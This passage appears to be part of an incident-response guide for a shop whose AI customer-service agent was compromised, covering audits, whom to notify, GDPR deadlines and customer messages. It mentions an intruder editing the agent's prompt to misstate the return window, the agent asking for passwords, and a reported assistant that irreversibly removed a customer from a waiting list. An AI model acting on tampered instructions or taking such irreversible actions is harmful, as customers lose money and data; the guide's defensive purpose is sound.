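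Besides reviewing the agent's decisions, the shop should check which emails it sent, which records it copied, what it wrote to memory and whether it gave work to other agents. The shop can still pay a refund that the agent wrongly refused, but some actions can't be undone, such as copying a customer record. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. That was unintended behaviour rather than tampering, but the same problem can arise after a break-in.

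### Whom to tell

The shop should contact the providers of the platform and the payment service during the investigation. A cloud provider may hold records that the customer can't see, and may find that the same intruder reached other customers. If the shop has discovered a new flaw in open-source software, it should tell the maintainers privately so that they can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw.

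If customers can still protect themselves, they need to hear quickly. If the agent asked for passwords, the shop should send a same-day warning to everyone who used it during that period, without waiting to find out exactly who answered. It should send the warning through a channel the intruder doesn't control.

Legal deadlines can also start before the investigation ends. Tech Jack Solutions advises telling the head of security and the lawyers immediately if an agent has changed production data or used financial systems without a documented approval. It says the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law), HIPAA (the US health-privacy law) and US state breach laws may require the company to report the incident. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

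Breach notification laws fit stolen customer records better than altered decisions. The GDPR counts unauthorised alteration of personal data as a breach, so a false note in a customer's file may well qualify. But if an intruder edits the prompt so that the agent tells everyone the return window is 7 days instead of 30, customers lose refunds even though nobody has stolen or changed their data, and a breach law may not require the shop to tell anyone. US state laws may leave the same gap, because they generally apply when someone obtains certain kinds of personal information. Consumer law, contracts or industry rules may still require a notice, and the shop should ask a lawyer which ones apply.

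Even if no law requires it, the shop should write to the affected customers, because anyone who believed the 7-day rule has no reason to complain. The message should give the dates, explain what the agent may have got wrong and offer a new decision by a member of staff.
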